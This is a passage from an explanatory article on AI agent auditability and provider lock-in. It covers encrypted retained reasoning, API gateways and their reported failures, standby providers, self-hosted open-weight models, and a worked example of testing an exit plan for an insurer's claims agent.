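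OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, has since found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort with a harness that treats all providers alike and lets the model carry forward written notes. With OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 98.6% and cost a third less. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

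This would help little with a claims email that takes three requests to handle, but it might help a lot with an agent that spends days on a disputed claim. The insurer using that agent would then find it harder to leave the provider.

The insurer can store this state on its own machines, as OpenAI's *Compaction* describes, but can't use it with other providers because they can't decrypt it. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* documents the same kind of encrypted block for Grok.

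Even switching between one provider's models can lose the agent's state. Anthropic says that only Fable 5.1 or a newer model can use the reasoning Fable 5.1 produced. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves from Fable 5.2 to any other model, such as Opus 5.5, loses Fable 5.2's reasoning, but the request still succeeds. The agent would continue without that reasoning, and ordinary error monitoring would not detect the loss.

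*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* concludes that developers should treat state held by the provider, such as retained reasoning, as a temporary optimisation and keep the authoritative record elsewhere. That is good advice, though the article makes the lock-in sound more permanent than it is. When a developer switches providers, tasks already under way lose their retained reasoning, but new tasks can use the new provider's own version of it.

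The harness can limit that loss by saving a handover note at each stage of a long task, listing the facts found, the actions taken and the steps remaining. The agent can still use the encrypted state while it stays with the provider. Engineers should specify a format for the notes, because without one, models may not write for human readers. For example, one of Astra's notes in the puzzle games reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

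### Routing requests through a gateway

A gateway is software between a company's agents and its providers. All agents send their requests to the gateway in one format, and the gateway translates each request, adds the right API key and forwards it. Engineers can then change models in one place.

For an audit, the gateway is mainly useful for keeping a single record of which model each agent in the company called and what the agent sent and received. Gartner's Kjell Carlsson suggested to IT Brew that many companies don't even have a list of their agents. If only the gateway holds the providers' API keys, an unregistered agent can't reach those accounts without leaving an entry. But the gateway doesn't record the email leaving the mail server, so the insurer still needs the harness's own log.

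A gateway also doesn't make encrypted state portable. Vercel's gateway forwards compaction requests to OpenAI and returns the result unchanged. Routing can even break state that would otherwise work. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, spread one conversation across accounts belonging to different organisations. OpenAI's encrypted reasoning works only for the organisation that received it, so follow-up requests failed until LiteLLM began sending them back to the original account.

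The software may be free, but the insurer has to run it and keep it secure. A hosted gateway saves that work and adds another company that handles customers' data. Either kind adds a point at which every agent can fail at once. LiteLLM publishes unusually candid reports of its own failures, which include these from 2026:

| Month | What went wrong | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| March | A logging bug could copy API keys into logs and traces | Anyone who could read the logs might use the keys |
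| July | The gateway moved instructions to a different part of requests bound for Amazon Bedrock | The harness's log no longer matched what the provider received |
| September | Records of failed requests filled the memory of one customer's servers | The gateway went down while a provider was also failing |
| October | LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published a version containing malware | A valid signature was no protection |

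The July fault disrupted Anthropic's prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper. Some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled, though the answers were correct and no request returned an error.

An earlier attack in March affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to the OECD's automated incident summary, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that the company then moved to a new release system with stronger checks. That system did not prevent the October attack. Other vendors' gateways may fail as often, and those vendors may publish less about it. The insurer can protect itself by waiting a week or two before installing routine updates, since LiteLLM withdrew the October version within a day. It should also log requests on both sides of the gateway, so that an auditor can see what the gateway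 changed.

### Qualifying a second provider

To qualify a second provider, the insurer adapts its agent to another company's model and runs the acceptance tests an agent must pass before release. It then keeps that version ready for use.

Having a second provider mainly protects against outages, but it also helps establish what caused an error. Suppose the exact request behind the policyholder's email produces a leak in 6% of replays on the usual model. If a second provider's model leaks almost as often, the insurer should closely examine its own instructions and query. If the second model almost never leaks, the first model is at least part of the cause. The comparison can mislead, because models from different developers share many errors and the second model can't read the first one's encrypted reasoning.

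The tests are cheap to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's, so the 15-cent test run now costs 12 cents, and 3,000 runs cost $360. Most of the expense is the time people spend rewriting instructions, reading transcripts and negotiating another contract. An insurer that already uses another developer's model as a grader has already done some of this work.

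The software company 6sense keeps a bank of tests for its agents. Its product and technology chief, Kimberly Bloomston, told IT Brew that the tests turn a change of model "from a leap of faith into a regression test". 6sense also minimizes the parts that are hardest to move, such as fine-tuned models and prompts written around one model's quirks. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces to make documents searchable, are also among the hardest parts to move. A different model can't use them, so a company that switches models would have to process every document again.

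A standby model becomes unreliable if nobody uses it. The provider may retire it, or engineers may repeatedly change the agent's instructions and test the changes only on the main model. Running the test suite on both models every month would catch both problems. A standby may also share a weakness with the main provider. Two American companies could receive the same export order, and two models on the same cloud could go down together. In a large outage, many other customers would probably switch at the same time, so the insurer should find out how much capacity its contract with the second provider guarantees.

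### One provider or several

The insurer has good reasons to stay with one provider. Its staff have to learn only one set of controls, and controls differ between providers. For example, Anthropic returns a refusal with a success code, while OpenAI returns a cybersecurity block as an error. Fewer companies hold customers' data. The agent can make full use of retained reasoning, and the insurer can spend its whole testing budget on one system.

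If the insurer splits 3,000 clean runs equally between two models, the upper bound on each one's violation rate is 0.2%, compared with 0.1% if all the runs were on one model. But a standby needs less testing than a model in daily use. With 300 runs on the standby and 2,700 on the main model, the standby's bound is 1% and the main model's is 0.11%, only slightly higher than if it had all 3,000 runs.

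The other objections also apply mostly to dividing live traffic between providers. A standby tested on invented customers receives no personal data until the insurer switches to it, and the main agent can use all of its provider's features in the meantime.

A second Anthropic model would have been enough during the June suspension, so the suspension is a limited argument for using several providers. The insurer should start by adding a second model from the same provider, which is the cheapest protection. This would not help if the provider suspended the insurer's account, had an outage across all its models or became the subject of a wider order. An insurer might accept those risks if its staff could answer claims by hand for three weeks. Otherwise, it should pay for a second provider and, in most cases, keep it as a tested standby.

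### Running an open-weight model

An insurer that downloads a model's weights and runs them on machines it controls has the most complete audit evidence. It can hash the file to show that it used the same weights in March and June, and it can log the full reasoning trace and the probability of every token. No provider can retire the model, redirect the insurer's requests or add hidden instructions.

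Runs can also be repeatable if the serving software uses the slower calculations that remove the effect of batch size and the log includes the seed. An investigator could then reproduce the policyholder's email word for word, which is impossible on a hosted API. Anyone with the published weights and the same software, settings and type of chip could do the same, so a policyholder's lawyer who doubted the insurer's log could hire an expert to rerun the logged request and compare the result.

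None of this would make the model understandable, because its weights contain no readable rules and even a full trace can omit the decision that mattered.

The best open models also trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of four months on its index of overall capability between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills, with about seven months on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly in September and six to seven months on cybersecurity in October. UK AISI estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

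A lag of this size may not matter for drafting claims emails. If a closed model did the job well enough in the spring, an open model could probably do it by the autumn. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models commercially successful. But a capability index doesn't measure how often a model leaks data, so the insurer would have to run its own tests.

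Hardware is a large part of the cost. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits each, the weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, so the insurer would need at least three such servers for one copy, plus room for the conversations and a spare in case of failure. Smaller models need far less hardware and may be good enough for narrow tasks.

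The insurer would also take over work that the provider used to do. It would have to find faults like the compiler fault that degraded Claude in 2025, with fewer users to notice them. The model's weights would stay fixed, so their flaws would remain until someone tested and installed a replacement. The consultancy BCG points out that open weights create new dependencies on a particular version of the model, the infrastructure that runs it and the people who operate it. If only two engineers understand the system and both leave, the insurer may be worse off than it was with a provider.

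Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is a cheaper compromise. The host might not run the promised weights, but the insurer can test the hosted model against a trusted copy.

### Testing an exit

Whichever arrangement it chooses, the insurer doesn't know whether it can leave until it tries. DORA requires a tested exit plan for critical functions, and a trial with one workflow is a practical way to begin. For the claims agent, it could go like this:

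1. The insurer picks one workflow, such as emails about the status of a claim, and writes down the loss of quality and the delay it would tolerate.
2. Engineers copy the agent to a test environment and remove the old provider's API key. Anything that still depends on that provider, such as a hosted web search or the model that grades the tests, will now fail visibly.
3. They connect the new model and run the acceptance tests before changing any instructions.
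4. They adapt the agent, record the hours they spend, and run the tests again with some scenarios they have not seen.
5. They take a few half-finished tasks from the old agent and try to complete them from the plain-text records.

Suppose the test has 400 different scenarios and produces these invented results:

| | Old model | New model, first evening | New model, after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
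| Runs that passed | 380 (95%) | 352 (88%) | 372 (93%) |
| Emails with a stranger's data | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Staff hours so far | None | 30 | 140 |

The final loss of two percentage points could be chance, since the true difference is between five points worse and one point better. The fall to 88% on the first evening is too large to be chance. The insurer would get the results in the last column if it had 60 days' notice of a model's retirement, but those in the middle column, including the leaks, if an order arrived on a Friday evening. In that case, it might prefer to have staff write the emails until the engineers finish. If 93% is acceptable, the insurer can avoid that choice next time by keeping the adapted version up to date.

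The test should also cover old evidence. Once the insurer leaves a provider, it can no longer replay past requests on that provider's models or use its archive of encrypted reasoning. Before a planned exit, it should therefore finish the replays for open complaints, export the usage records and ask the provider to preserve what it holds about any disputed request. The insurer can get these rights more easily when it first negotiates the contract. In IT Brew, Carlsson advises companies to think about exit while writing the contract, including how they will get their data and agents out.

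### Three arrangements compared

The table compares the evidence available under each arrangement for the five questions an audit must answer, assuming the insurer keeps good logs wherever it can.

| Audit question | Provider runs the loop | Own harness, hosted model | Own harness, self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The provider's event history, which the insurer can check against its own mail server and database | A full record of the insurer's own tools; the provider's account of any hosted ones | A full record of every tool call and every token |
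| In what context? | The stored conversation, without the full reasoning or the provider's hidden instructions | Everything the harness sent and received, with the same two gaps | The complete prompt and the full reasoning trace |
| Did it follow the rules? | Clear only if the provider's history and the insurer's approval records contain the necessary fields | Clear for any checkable rule whose fields the harness logs | The same as with a hosted model |
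| What was responsible? | Hard to establish, because the provider can change both the model and the harness | The insurer can test its own parts, and can replay requests until the provider retires the model | The insurer can replay requests indefinitely and study the model's internals, but may still find no readable cause |
| Can an outsider trust the record? | The provider keeps it and has its own interest in the result; the insurer may be able to delete it | Yes, if the insurer links entries with hashes and lodges them outside; the provider's usage export is a partial check | Yes, with the same protections; no provider holds a second record, but an outsider can rerun logged requests on the published weights |
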